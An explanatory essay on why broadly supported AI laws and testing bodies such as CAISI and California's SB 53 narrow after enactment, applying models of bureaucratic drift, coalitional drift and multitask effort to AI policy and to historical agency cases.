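# How broadly supported AI measures narrow after they are enacted

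## What happens to an AI law after it passes

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, executive orders and publicly funded programmes, and most of these leave some details undecided when they take effect. Lawmakers write a duty in general terms, or set up a public body and give it a list of tasks. Over the following years, officials, drafting groups, standards committees and prosecutors decide what that wording requires.

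Many AI measures pass because several groups support them for different reasons. Such a law, order or programme is a *multi-purpose measure*. The people who carry it out may serve one of its purposes and neglect the rest. Someone who backed an AI law out of fear of an engineered pandemic could find, a few years later, that it mostly produces benchmarks for office software, even though every word about pandemics is still in the law. Some provisions against catastrophe have been neglected in this way, and others have not.

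### Four reasons to want the same body

By 2024 the United States had a public body that tested AI models, the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. It had no statute behind it, and in July of that year more than 45 organisations asked Congress for one. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists the signatories, an unusually mixed group. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the defence contractor Palantir, as well as the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge and an ethics centre at Duquesne University. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which worry about AI causing a catastrophe, also signed. A second letter that October drew over 60 signatories, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech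 Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. By then committees in both chambers had advanced bipartisan bills, but Congress passed neither, and supporters were still asking for a statute in the middle of 2026.

The supporters wanted different things. When two senators reintroduced one of the bills in February 2026, the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) included their endorsements. A software trade association wanted benchmarks and help promoting American AI abroad. The Alliance for Secure AI wanted models that people can trust, and SeedAI wanted closer ties between government, companies and researchers. The long title of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is broad enough to cover all these aims, since it includes evaluation tools, research, the success of "companies of all sizes", and "other purposes".

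A *constituency* is a group with a stake in how officials carry out a measure. Four matter for AI. Industry wants predictable rules, preferably voluntary ones, and a government seal of approval that helps it sell its products. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan, found that companies broadly favoured light-touch regulation but were far from unanimous. Civil-rights and ethics groups want systems tested for discrimination, surveillance and harm to workers or consumers, and they want someone held responsible when a system fails. Shortly before the White House published its plan in July 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, joined more than 90 organisations in launching a rival "People's AI Action Plan" on behalf of labour, consumer and environmental groups.

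National-security bodies want to know what a model could do for an attacker, preferably early. In June 2026, Babin argued for the testing body before the House science committee almost entirely on the grounds of cybersecurity and American leadership (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). People focused on catastrophic risk want models tested before release for help with biological weapons, for large cyberattacks and for escaping human control. Provisions aimed at such mass-casualty or irreversible harm are *catastrophe-relevant content*. The security agencies share the interest in weapons and hacking, but they have a less obvious reason to fund work on AI escaping human control.

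All four constituencies can support the body while it exists mostly on paper, but a budget forces it to choose among their priorities. In a letter asking for more funding, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories noted that Congress had set aside $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The software trade association estimated that the institute's British counterpart had ten times the staff and funding. CAISI's team cannot build bias audits, export benchmarks, cyber tests and pre-release weapons tests all at once, and formal models of agencies with several goals are meant to predict which task will be neglected.

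### Who decides, and who can undo it

The first step is delegation, in which the legislature picks a body to carry out the measure and decides how much to leave to it. As a rule, only the legislature can take the task back, though a president can if the task came from an executive order. The legislature may also split a measure between two bodies that answer to very different people. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, described a draft federal bill under which CAISI, part of a standards agency, would write the rules on AI audits and state attorneys general would enforce them.

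The agency then writes rules and guidance. In the United States, a binding rule normally has to go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and officials must consider the comments before they issue the final rule (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). A court can strike the rule down, Congress can overturn it, and a later administration can replace it by going through the procedure again. Guidance, an agency's published reading of the law, is much easier to withdraw. Agencies often consider comments without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

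Codes and standards supply technical detail that a statute leaves out. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable *general-purpose AI models* (models usable for many tasks and built into many products) to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, these duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice contains the specific measures. The code's drafters therefore decide much of what the duties involve in practice. The European Commission can reject an inadequate code and set common rules instead, and companies can decline to sign the code.

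The head of an agency, and the minister or president who appointed them, mostly decide its staff and mission. Without a vote in the legislature, a new head can replace fairness researchers with weapons specialists, or the reverse, and can rename the body, as happened to the AI Safety Institute in 2025. The next head can undo all of it. The letters to Congress were meant to fix this weakness, because a mission set in statute is harder to change than one announced in a press release.

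At the enforcement stage, an agency or a prosecutor chooses which cases to bring. Judges can dismiss a bad case but can seldom require one to be brought, because American courts presume that an agency's refusal to act is within its discretion. Finally, the legislature may amend the law, perhaps with new members and after several more years of lobbying, and undoing that change takes another amendment.

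Changing course takes far more people at some of these points than at others. Passing a statute takes legislative majorities and usually an executive's signature, and the votes are public. Changing hiring policy or enforcement priorities takes only a handful of officials and may leave no document. One would therefore expect quiet narrowing to happen mostly in the middle of the process and to be easier to reverse there.

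### What counts as drift

*Implementation drift* is a change in what a measure does in practice after enactment, while its legal text stays the same. In *bureaucratic drift*, the change happens because the agency carrying out the law wants something different from the coalition that passed it. In *coalitional drift*, it happens because new politicians take control of the agency or the old ones change their minds. To establish either, an observer compares later practice with the enacted text, though it is easy to choose the wrong starting point.

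State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires certain developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It also serves other purposes, including protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cloud for "safe and equitable" research (California Legislature, analysis of *SB 53*).

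The bill was a good deal stronger in July 2025 than in September. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, traced the changes:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per event.
- In the July draft, companies had to report theft or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) if this could lead to safety risks. After 5 September they had to report it only if someone suffered injury or death.
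- Whistleblower protection shrank to employees in critical safety roles and left out contractors.
- A duty to hire outside auditors disappeared.

One edit instead broadened the measure by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Wiener's office said the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but it would not say who had asked for which change.

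These changes were compromises made before enactment, not drift after it, and the signed text is what the coalition obtained. Anyone who compares California's current practice with the July draft will blame enforcers for changes that legislators agreed to. Still, the compromises did weaken the bill, largely by removing content relevant to catastrophic risk. CSIS found that lawmakers added an audit duty in July and removed it before the final text, under which developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, a similar statute, also lost its audit duty before it was signed. Removal was not inevitable, since Illinois kept an audit duty in its frontier AI bill, SB 315.

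Open repeal is easier to recognise than drift, because someone has to sign it on a particular date. For example, the Biden administration issued a memorandum in 2021 that committed agencies to evidence-based decisions, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

Drift and regulatory capture can occur together, but they are different. In ordinary speech, capture means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture if it goes against the public interest and does so because industry influenced policymakers. They stress that plenty of industry influence is harmless or useful, for instance when companies supply expertise that the regulator lacks. Drift requires neither harm to the public interest nor industry influence. A testing body that drops its fairness work to please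 the intelligence agencies has drifted, even if no company influenced it. Capture can also happen without drift, if companies get their way while the statute is still a draft. Capture is harder to prove than drift because it takes evidence of influence and an agreed idea of the public interest. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, the answers included 14 different goals for regulation, and most interviewees did not think that industry had yet captured American AI policy.

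Political scientists use "drift", or more often *policy drift*, in another sense. In *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), it occurs when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. For example, the US minimum wage loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. The idea goes back to *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004). SB 53 could drift this way because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models below that threshold, the law will not cover them, even though no official has reinterpreted it.

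Hacker and his co-authors reserve the term *conversion* for turning a rule to purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts to use it against labour unions. Implementation drift is closer to conversion than to policy drift because it requires someone to reinterpret the rule. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, concede that conversion and policy drift overlap when the people carrying out a policy reinterpret its ambiguous rules.

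### Which constituency is the largest

A measure may drift towards the *dominant constituency*, the group with the most influence in the body that carries it out. Influence is hard to measure, and a group's share of public comments may not reflect it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined the 326 comments submitted when a US agency asked in 2024 whether developers should release the weights of powerful models openly. Individuals submitted 74% of the comments and firms 9%, but Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials had not been responsive to what commenters told them.

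The group that ranks first in a set of comments can depend on how the comments are filtered and measured. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, at least 8,327 of which were under two pages and came from individuals. After they removed comments under two pages, duplicates and unreadable files, 2,664 remained, and business was the largest group, with 709. At equal length, a comment from a civil-society organisation cited about 2.3 times as many sources as one from a business, so ranking by evidence cited would favour civil society over business.

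Industry looks more clearly dominant when influence is measured by money. It hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in the United States in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues quote. Staffing may suggest a different constituency, since an agency that hears mainly from companies can still recruit mainly from the security services. Whoever appoints the agency's head has political control, and a single election can transfer that control without changing the comments the agency receives, its budget or its employees. A claim that one constituency dominates an agency should therefore state which measure it uses.

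### Six fates of a provision

A provision's *fate* is its state at a given date. Six cover most cases.

| Fate | Test |
|---|---|
| Operating | Officials apply it to everyone the text covers, and outsiders can see the results. |
| Narrowed | Officials apply it to fewer companies, risks or situations than the text covers. |
| Operating in secret | The work goes on, but outsiders cannot see the results. |
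| Unenforced | The duty binds, someone breaks it, and no authority responds. |
| Delayed | Lawmakers have put off the start date, and the new date has not arrived. |
| Repealed | The words are no longer in the law. |

Delay and repeal normally change the legal text, so they don't count as implementation drift even when they have the same practical effect. Delay is fairly common. In October 2025, for example, Newsom signed a bill postponing the California AI Transparency Act, a separate statute that was due to take effect in January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

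Secrecy divides a law's supporters. If a government laboratory tests models for help with biological weapons and passes the results only to security officials, a person worried about pandemics may have most of what she wanted, while a group that wanted public accountability has nothing. Some statutes allow secrecy from the start. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from their published safety plans and gives the state no authority to see the redacted text, so a heavily redacted plan in California is not evidence that the law narrowed after it passed.

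The hardest distinction to make is between a provision that is operating and one that is unenforced, because an absence of prosecutions could mean either that everybody obeys the law or that nobody applies it. Telling the two apart takes evidence of a breach, which for most AI duties only the company itself can supply.

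## Why an agency with several goals favours one

A legislature that gives an agency several duties can't easily see how hard the agency is working on each one, and when it can, its members may disagree about whether to step in. Economists have built a model of divided effort around the first problem, and political scientists have built a model of drift around the second. Both models are older than any AI law. The evidence for them comes from American officials, including forest rangers and oil inspectors, and only partly supports them.

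### How far an agency can move policy

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) studies how politicians keep control of an agency after a law has passed. *The Political Economy of Law*, which the three wrote under the joint name McNollgast, sets out the underlying model as a line with each actor's preferred policy marked on it.

Suppose an AI testing body has a fixed budget. Its possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, where each number is the tenths of the budget spent on tests for catastrophic risk. The rest pays for benchmarks that industry wants. Two lawmakers can each block a new statute. One would ideally spend 2 tenths on catastrophic risk and the other 6, and each dislikes a policy more the further it is from that ideal. They settle on 5, perhaps because the lawmaker at 2 got something in another bill. The statute describes the deal loosely,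 so no court will enforce the exact figure.

Suppose the officials who run the body prefer 3 and move policy there through their spending. The lawmaker at 6 wants to go back to 5, but the lawmaker at 2 blocks the bill that would do so, because 3 is one step from her ideal and 5 is three steps away. Policy stays at 3, and the text of the law never changes.

Officials who prefer 1 can't keep spending there. If they spend only 1 tenth, both lawmakers want more, and they can agree on a new statute somewhere between 2 and 3. The lawmaker at 2 won't go beyond 3, which is as far from her ideal as 1 is. The officials do at least as well by choosing 2 themselves, since the lawmaker at 2 will then block any change.

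The same reasoning applies with more players. McNollgast show that an agency can move policy anywhere between the two most extreme ideal points among those whose consent a new law needs. In the United States, that consent must come from the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto, which shortens the range somewhat.

The length of that range matters a great deal for a measure with several purposes. If the lawmakers had been at 4 and 6, the officials could have moved policy by at most one step in either direction. A coalition whose members want very different things can readily pass a law but has trouble defending it, because almost any reading of the law will suit somebody with the power to block a correction. A constituency gets no protection from this mechanism unless someone with blocking power shares its aims.

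The lawmaker at 2 conceded three steps to get a deal and won two of them back during implementation, without a vote. Legislators and the president each have a reason to pressure the agency after a deal, so McCubbins and colleagues treat the agency's structure and procedures as an agreement by which they restrain one another. In 1977, for example, Congress rewrote the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) procedure for making air pollution rules, requiring a fuller written record and clearer reasons for each decision.

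The threat of complaints further limits how far officials can move policy. Suppose an advocacy group wants 5 and can get it restored by going to court, but the effort is as bad for the group as losing one step on the line. The officials can then get away with 4, but if they try 3 the group will sue. McNollgast point out that the group may never have to complain, because officials who expect a complaint will stay within the limit. This only works if somebody notices the change and has a stake in it. People refused loans by a biased system can complain, but a future pandemic has no victims yet who could do so.

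Lawmakers could shrink the range by writing the figure into the statute, but they often choose not to. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of this literature, reports that in most such models lawmakers give an agency more discretion when they are less sure than the agency what a policy will do, and less when the agency's preferences differ from theirs. Lawmakers who regulate AI are very unsure what their policies will do, so AI statutes are likely to be loosely worded and to leave a lot of room for drift, even when competently drafted.

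The model's weak point is that an observer has to know what the officials want, and Gersen finds no consensus on this. Agencies do not always try to expand their budgets and powers, although an older school assumed they did. The EPA told the Supreme Court that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for years that it could regulate tobacco before it reversed its position. If an observer infers an agency's preferences from its actions, the model will fit every case without explaining any. The observer needs other evidence of those preferences, such as how officials trained or what a new director said before taking the job.

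### When the politicians change

The argument so far assumes that the same politicians stay in office. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a commentary that the *Virginia Law Review* printed alongside the 1989 article, pointed out that they usually don't, and that a coalition should worry about its successors as well as its agency. The problem of successors is called coalitional drift, or legislative drift in Gersen's terms. The obvious protection against one kind of drift makes the other worse.

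In the testing body's case, suppose the president who signed the law wants 5 and may lose the next election to a rival who wants 2. If the agency does whatever the sitting president wants, the coalition gets its target of 5 for now but 2 after a defeat, which is three steps off. If the law instead insulates the agency, for example with a board whose members serve long fixed terms, the officials' own preference of 3 prevails under either president, which is two steps off. If *p* is the chance of defeat, the agency that follows the president misses the coalition's target by 3*p* steps on average, and the insulated one misses it by 2. The coalition therefore does better with an agency that follows the president as long as *p* is below two-thirds.

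That threshold depends heavily on whom the agency employs. If its officials had preferred 4, insulation would have left policy one step from the coalition's preference, and the coalition would have gained from it whenever the chance of defeat exceeded one-third. A coalition that can staff an agency with people who share its aims should therefore be much keener to make it independent.

Politicians seem to reason this way. Gersen cites work by Craig Volden, who found that American state legislators use insulated boards more when they are less certain who will hold power later. This is evidence of what legislators expect, but it doesn't show whether the boards resisted later politicians. *Agency Design and Political Control* reports "virtually no empirical scholarship" linking an agency's design to how it responds to politicians, and attributes this to a basic problem of research design.

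One of the few direct tests of the theory contradicted it. Steven Balla studied how the federal agency that ran Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, handled comments on a new scheme for paying doctors. If procedure favoured the groups that Congress meant to help, the agency should have responded most to the doctors who stood to gain from the scheme. According to Gersen, it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. Balla studied only one rule at one agency, so more evidence is needed on who shapes rules by commenting on them.

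CAISI, the American testing body, sits at the obedient end of the scale, since it still has no statute behind it.

### Why effort goes where people notice it

The drift model assumes that someone wants something different, but the other model does not need this assumption. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published that second model in 1991 to explain how firms pay employees who have several tasks, and *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applied it to American federal agencies.

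Suppose an agency has one unit of effort to divide between two goals, so that e₁ + e₂ = 1. Its officials choose the split that makes the following sum as large as possible:

w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since an agency's first inspector achieves more than its hundredth. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the agency benefits from doing well on each goal. Public agencies rarely pay bonuses, but as Biber notes, Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget, widen its powers or call its head to an unpleasant hearing, and the president can dismiss political appointees.

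At the best split, officials gain nothing by moving a little more effort from one goal to the other. That requires w₁/√e₁ = w₂/√e₂. Squaring both sides, and using the fact that the two efforts add up to one, gives the share that goes to goal 2:

e₂ = w₂² / (w₁² + w₂²)

With equal weights, each goal gets half the effort. Suppose the public cares equally about both goals, but somebody notices success on goal 1 with probability 0.9 and success on goal 2 with probability 0.1. If officials get credit only for what people notice, these probabilities become the weights. Success on goal 1 is nine times as likely to be noticed, but goal 1 gets 81 times as much effort, which leaves goal 2 with 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, of the total.

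The public is worse off under the lopsided split. Under an even split, each goal produces √0.5, or about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Under the lopsided split, goal 1 produces 0.99 and goal 2 produces 0.11, for a total of 1.10. Total output is roughly a fifth lower and the output of goal 2 is more than four-fifths lower, but anyone who follows only goal 1 sees a marked improvement.

The 1.2% figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the square root. With logarithms instead, goal 2 would get 10% of the effort. Whichever curve is used, the less visible goal gets less effort than its importance warrants, as long as the two goals compete for the same staff and money.

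That condition can fail, because some tasks make each other easier. Holmström and Milgrom distinguish these from tasks that get in each other's way, and Biber applies the distinction to government. An agency can pursue a hard-to-see goal quite well if the same work also serves a goal that people notice. For example, an AI testing body's test of whether a model can break into computer networks is useful to security agencies today and also bears on a possible catastrophe. A test of whether a model would resist human control has fewer other users.

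### Rare disasters and near-misses

Success at preventing rare disasters, for example, is hard to see. Suppose a type of accident has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a diligent agency halves that risk. Over ten years, a lazy agency would see no accident about 90% of the time, and the diligent one about 95% of the time. After a decade without an accident, a legislator has almost no basis for telling which kind of agency she has been funding. An agency that publishes standards can show her a list of what it has produced.

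If a visible near-miss raises the chance that people notice good preventive work from 0.1 to 0.5, goal 2's share of the effort under the formula rises from 1.2% to about 24%. If attention later fades and the chance falls to 0.2, the share drops below 5%. The model therefore predicts bursts of activity with long gaps between them, even if the danger stays constant or grows.

After a near miss, an agency also directs its extra effort to the kind of threat that caused it. A cyberattack that almost shuts down a power grid makes work on cyberattacks more visible, but not work on biological weapons. If the two teams share a budget, the biological weapons team could end up smaller than it was before the attack.

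### Timber, wildlife and the Forest Service

Biber concludes from the model that agencies will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. This can happen even when no industry has captured the agency and its staff sincerely want what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure of their sincerity and so rewards them for the results it can see.

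An agency could in principle stop favouring one goal by finding better ways to measure the one it neglects. Biber gives several reasons why it may not. Some goals, such as the beauty of a landscape, are hard to measure because they depend on taste. Others are expensive to measure. One researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking a single major bird species in one national forest could cost over $1 million a year. Agencies that can't pay well also tend to recruit people who believe in a particular mission, and they may have little interest in gathering evidence about a different one.

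His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress set up the national forests in the 1890s to protect water supplies and produce timber. A 1960 statute added wildlife, recreation and grazing, and another in 1976 required the service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. Timber is easy to count, and logging in the national forests kept rising through the late 1970s and the 1980s. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the service gave wildlife protection minimal funding and usually failed to do the monitoring its own plans called for. A second congressional office found similar problems with monitoring the next year.

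Biologists began to warn in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, but the service was slow to collect information. According to one historian whom Biber cites, officials preferred not to know more because what they learned could only hinder timber production. On this account, the service helped keep its wildlife goal hard to measure.

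The case fits the multitask model, but it fits other explanations too, as Biber admits. The White House and the congressional committees that controlled the budget pressed for more timber. The staff may also have preferred timber themselves, which looks more like bureaucratic drift. In the 1950s over 90% of the service's professional employees were foresters, and studies from the early 1980s found that employees generally ranked timber above environmental protection.

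Later surveys of employees suggest otherwise. By the early 1990s, employees thought the service should concentrate on things like wildlife and recreation, but reported that its main goal was still timber. Their preferences had changed but the agency's priorities had not yet, as one would expect if rewards and political pressure mattered more than what employees wanted. Inertia could also explain the lag.

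Biber also takes an example from the political scientist James Q. Wilson. The FBI long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and did much less about drug distribution and organised crime. Robberies were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug cases carried a risk of corruption and scandal. Both cases come from people looking for examples of neglect, so they can show how neglect happens but not how common it is.

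### A comparison of 144 federal agencies

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tried to find out how common this is. The White House budget office under Bush graded nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, and Carrigan used only the part of each grade that rated results, on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the scores of 1,062 programmes into scores for 144 agencies, then sorted the agencies into those that regulated, those that did other things such as making grants or running services, and those that did both.

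| Type of agency | Number | Average score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that mixed regulation with other work scored about nine points below all the others taken together, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The budget office also gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. After Carrigan adjusted for this and for each agency's budget size, the gap was 9.5 points, and it was the same when he compared only agencies within the same government department.

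Mixing functions doesn't seem to be a problem in general. Among agencies that combined other kinds of programme, such as research, loans or competitive grants, with different work, Carrigan found a significant penalty only for those whose mix included services delivered directly by federal employees. Staff in the mixed regulators were also a little less likely to strongly agree that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals (about 29%, against 32% elsewhere).

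These results support the view that having several goals is bad for an agency, but the mixed agencies seem to do both jobs equally badly. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their non-regulatory programmes 48.2. If the agencies were sacrificing regulation to their other work, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Carrigan takes this as evidence against the common story that such agencies neglect regulation.

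This finding counts against the multitask model but doesn't refute it. Equal averages could hide neglect within agencies. If half the agencies neglected their regulatory programmes and the other half neglected their other programmes, the two averages would be about the same. A better test would measure the gap between the two kinds of programme within each agency. The scores also rated programmes against written goals that could be checked, so an agency that met all of those goals but ignored a danger none of them mentioned would have scored well.

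The comparison is also limited because Carrigan could not follow agencies over time. He compared agencies with different structures, which were not assigned at random. Congress may give mixed duties to the agencies with the hardest problems.

### The offshore oil regulator

The best-known example of an agency with conflicting goals is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department from 1982. It leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Within about a month the Interior Secretary announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 three separate bodies had replaced it.

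Separating conflicting goals into different agencies was a standard response. As Carrigan recounts, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry. In both cases, reformers assumed that the visible, profitable goal of promoting nuclear power had crowded out safety.

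Carrigan examined the assumption for MMS by looking at where its employees worked, its budgets, the hearings at which its officials testified between 1982 and 2009, the statutes that Congress passed, spill records and opinion polls. He thought the conflict between goals was real but that the usual account overstates its importance. The agency had already separated much of its revenue work, centred in Colorado, from its offshore work, centred in Louisiana. Much of the pressure to put development first came from politicians and the public, who wanted the oil.

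If he is right, MMS was giving the politicians it answered to roughly what they asked for, so it wasn't drifting in the line model's sense. An inspector who held up production to guard against an unlikely blowout would have been the one going against their wishes. The multitask model fits the case better because it takes the weights as given, whoever set them. But it then gives little reason to expect reorganisation to help, since a separate safety agency would still have to get its budget from the same politicians.

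The space shuttle programme followed a similar course. McNollgast retell an account by the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, in which contractors and supporters of crewed spaceflight grew in number as spending on the shuttle rose, and Congress pressed NASA for an early launch despite doubts among the people who had to make the vehicle work. Everyone could see whether a launch happened on time, but the safety margin was not visible until *Challenger* broke up in 1986.

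Carrigan also defends mixed agencies, arguing that conflicting goals may still depend on the same information and people, and that separating the goals makes it harder for those people to work together. He cites the debate over the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics wanted to take away its role in supervising banks so that it could concentrate on interest rates. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that supervision gave the Fed knowledge it needed as a central bank, and Congress left the two functions together. An agency that combines functions can thus do worse than the average single-purpose agency and still do better than the two agencies that would replace it.

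The argument applies fairly directly to AI. An agency that helps companies with ordinary benchmarks gets to know their engineers and may get earlier access to their models. A separate office for catastrophic risk would have a clearer purpose, but might have to ask for that access as an outsider.

### Agencies moved into Homeland Security

A legislature or president can also change how an agency weighs its goals by adding a new one. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed 22 existing agencies. Many had work besides security. The Coast Guard, for example, also rescued sailors and protected fisheries. The statute required the Coast Guard to keep these missions intact.

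President George W. Bush first opposed a new department and then proposed one much larger than anybody else had suggested. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), by Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, argues that the plan appealed to him partly for reasons of domestic policy. The agencies acquired new security duties without budgets to match, so they had to take money and staff from their older work, including regulation that the administration had never much liked. This weakened the older duties without anyone having to repeal them. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast also suspect that the upheaval of the reorganisation made the country less secure, at least for a time.

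The multitask formula shows how strong the effect could be. An agency with two equally weighted goals gives half its effort to each. If the weight on one doubles while total effort stays the same, the other goal's share drops to a fifth, even if no one has turned against it.

The study is a history of a single reorganisation, and its claim about the president's motives is harder to establish than its claim about the agencies' resources. An administration that cared only about terrorism might have made the same transfer and left the same programmes short of money. The motive makes little difference to people who depend on those programmes, but it matters for predicting what happens next. A president who wants to weaken a programme will keep looking for ways to do so, while one who weakened it by accident might agree to restore the money.

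### What to expect of an AI measure

Applied to a multi-purpose AI measure, the models give different forecasts, and each of them could turn out wrong.

| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic drift | Practice moves towards what the officials already wanted, under the same politicians, and moves furthest where the coalition was most divided. | Officials with known and different aims carry out the original deal for years, although lawmakers are too divided to correct them. |
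| Coalitional drift | Practice changes soon after political control of the agency changes, and changes least where the law insulates the agency. | The change begins well before the politicians change, or insulated and obedient agencies shift equally. |
| Multitask | Work on rare disasters loses staff and money to work with visible results, whoever is in charge, and recovers for a while after a near-miss. | Preventive work that competes for the same budget keeps its share through quiet years, or a near-miss leaves that share unchanged. |

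None of these tests is easy to run, because they need figures for each goal on staff, spending and tests the agency has completed, which agencies seldom publish. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because work that has become secret looks to outsiders like work that has stopped.

The drift and multitask models are easiest to tell apart when an agency's leaders care a great deal about catastrophe. Under the drift model, catastrophe-relevant content won't shrink while those leaders keep their jobs, unless everyone with blocking power wants less of it. Under the multitask model, it will shrink anyway, because the leaders still have to show Congress results each year, and a prevented disaster is hard to show. If the agency's work changes within months of a new director with different priorities taking over, while the visibility of each task stays the same, preferences explain the change better than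 measurement does.

Under both models, catastrophe-relevant work can also do well. It should survive where officials want it and at least one person who can block a new law agrees with them, or where a powerful constituency notices and rewards the results. Security agencies are an obvious candidate. They would notice a test showing that an AI model can help build a weapon, and would probably pay for more tests, though they might want to keep the results secret.

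## Who shapes rules and technical standards

Officials rarely write a rule without outside help, and much of what they know about an industry comes from people with a stake in the outcome, often before the public sees a draft. A constituency can therefore change what an AI measure does without winning over the legislators who passed it or the president who appoints the agency's head.

### From first contacts to court review

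If Congress orders an agency to make developers test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, its officials must learn which tests exist, what they cost and how long they take before they can write anything. The developers have this information, so officials call them, visit them and read what they send. American administrative law puts few limits on these conversations and doesn't require officials to include the other constituencies. By the time officials have a draft, they have usually decided which companies it covers and what its main terms mean.

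If the rule is important enough, the draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. Its staff meet outside groups and can ask the agency for changes, and they review the rule again before it becomes final. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied these reviews and found that more lobbying was associated with larger changes to the text and that the process tended to favour business, according to *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, a summary of their work by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

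The notice and comment period begins only then and typically lasts a month or two. The agency must answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. A detailed objection backed by cost figures requires a fuller response than ten thousand copies of a form letter, because a judge may later review whether the agency properly addressed it.

Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that a rule doesn't bind people who had no chance to comment on it. If officials want to change the proposal too much, they have to publish a new one and start again. A group that got its preferred definition into the draft therefore has an advantage, because its opponents have to argue for a change that officials may be unable to make without a year's delay.

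After an agency publishes a rule, people the rule harms can sue. Judges may strike down a rule that the agency explained badly, but they don't write a better one themselves. A company facing a large compliance bill has more reason to pay for such a lawsuit than a charity does.

### What studies of commenting have found

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, tested whether agencies favour business when they revise proposed rules. They compared what commenters wanted with how the rules changed, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final text, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. The rules averaged fewer than 60 comments each, so most were probably routine, and the results might differ for widely publicised rules.

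A study of comments alone misses what happened before the proposal. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) tried to capture that stage too, following 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the first contacts, through the comment period, to the months and years after the final rule. Before a proposal appeared, industry averaged about 84 recorded contacts per rule, while public-interest groups averaged fewer than one. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms also wrote most of the detailed comments, and most of the changes between draft and final rule favored them.

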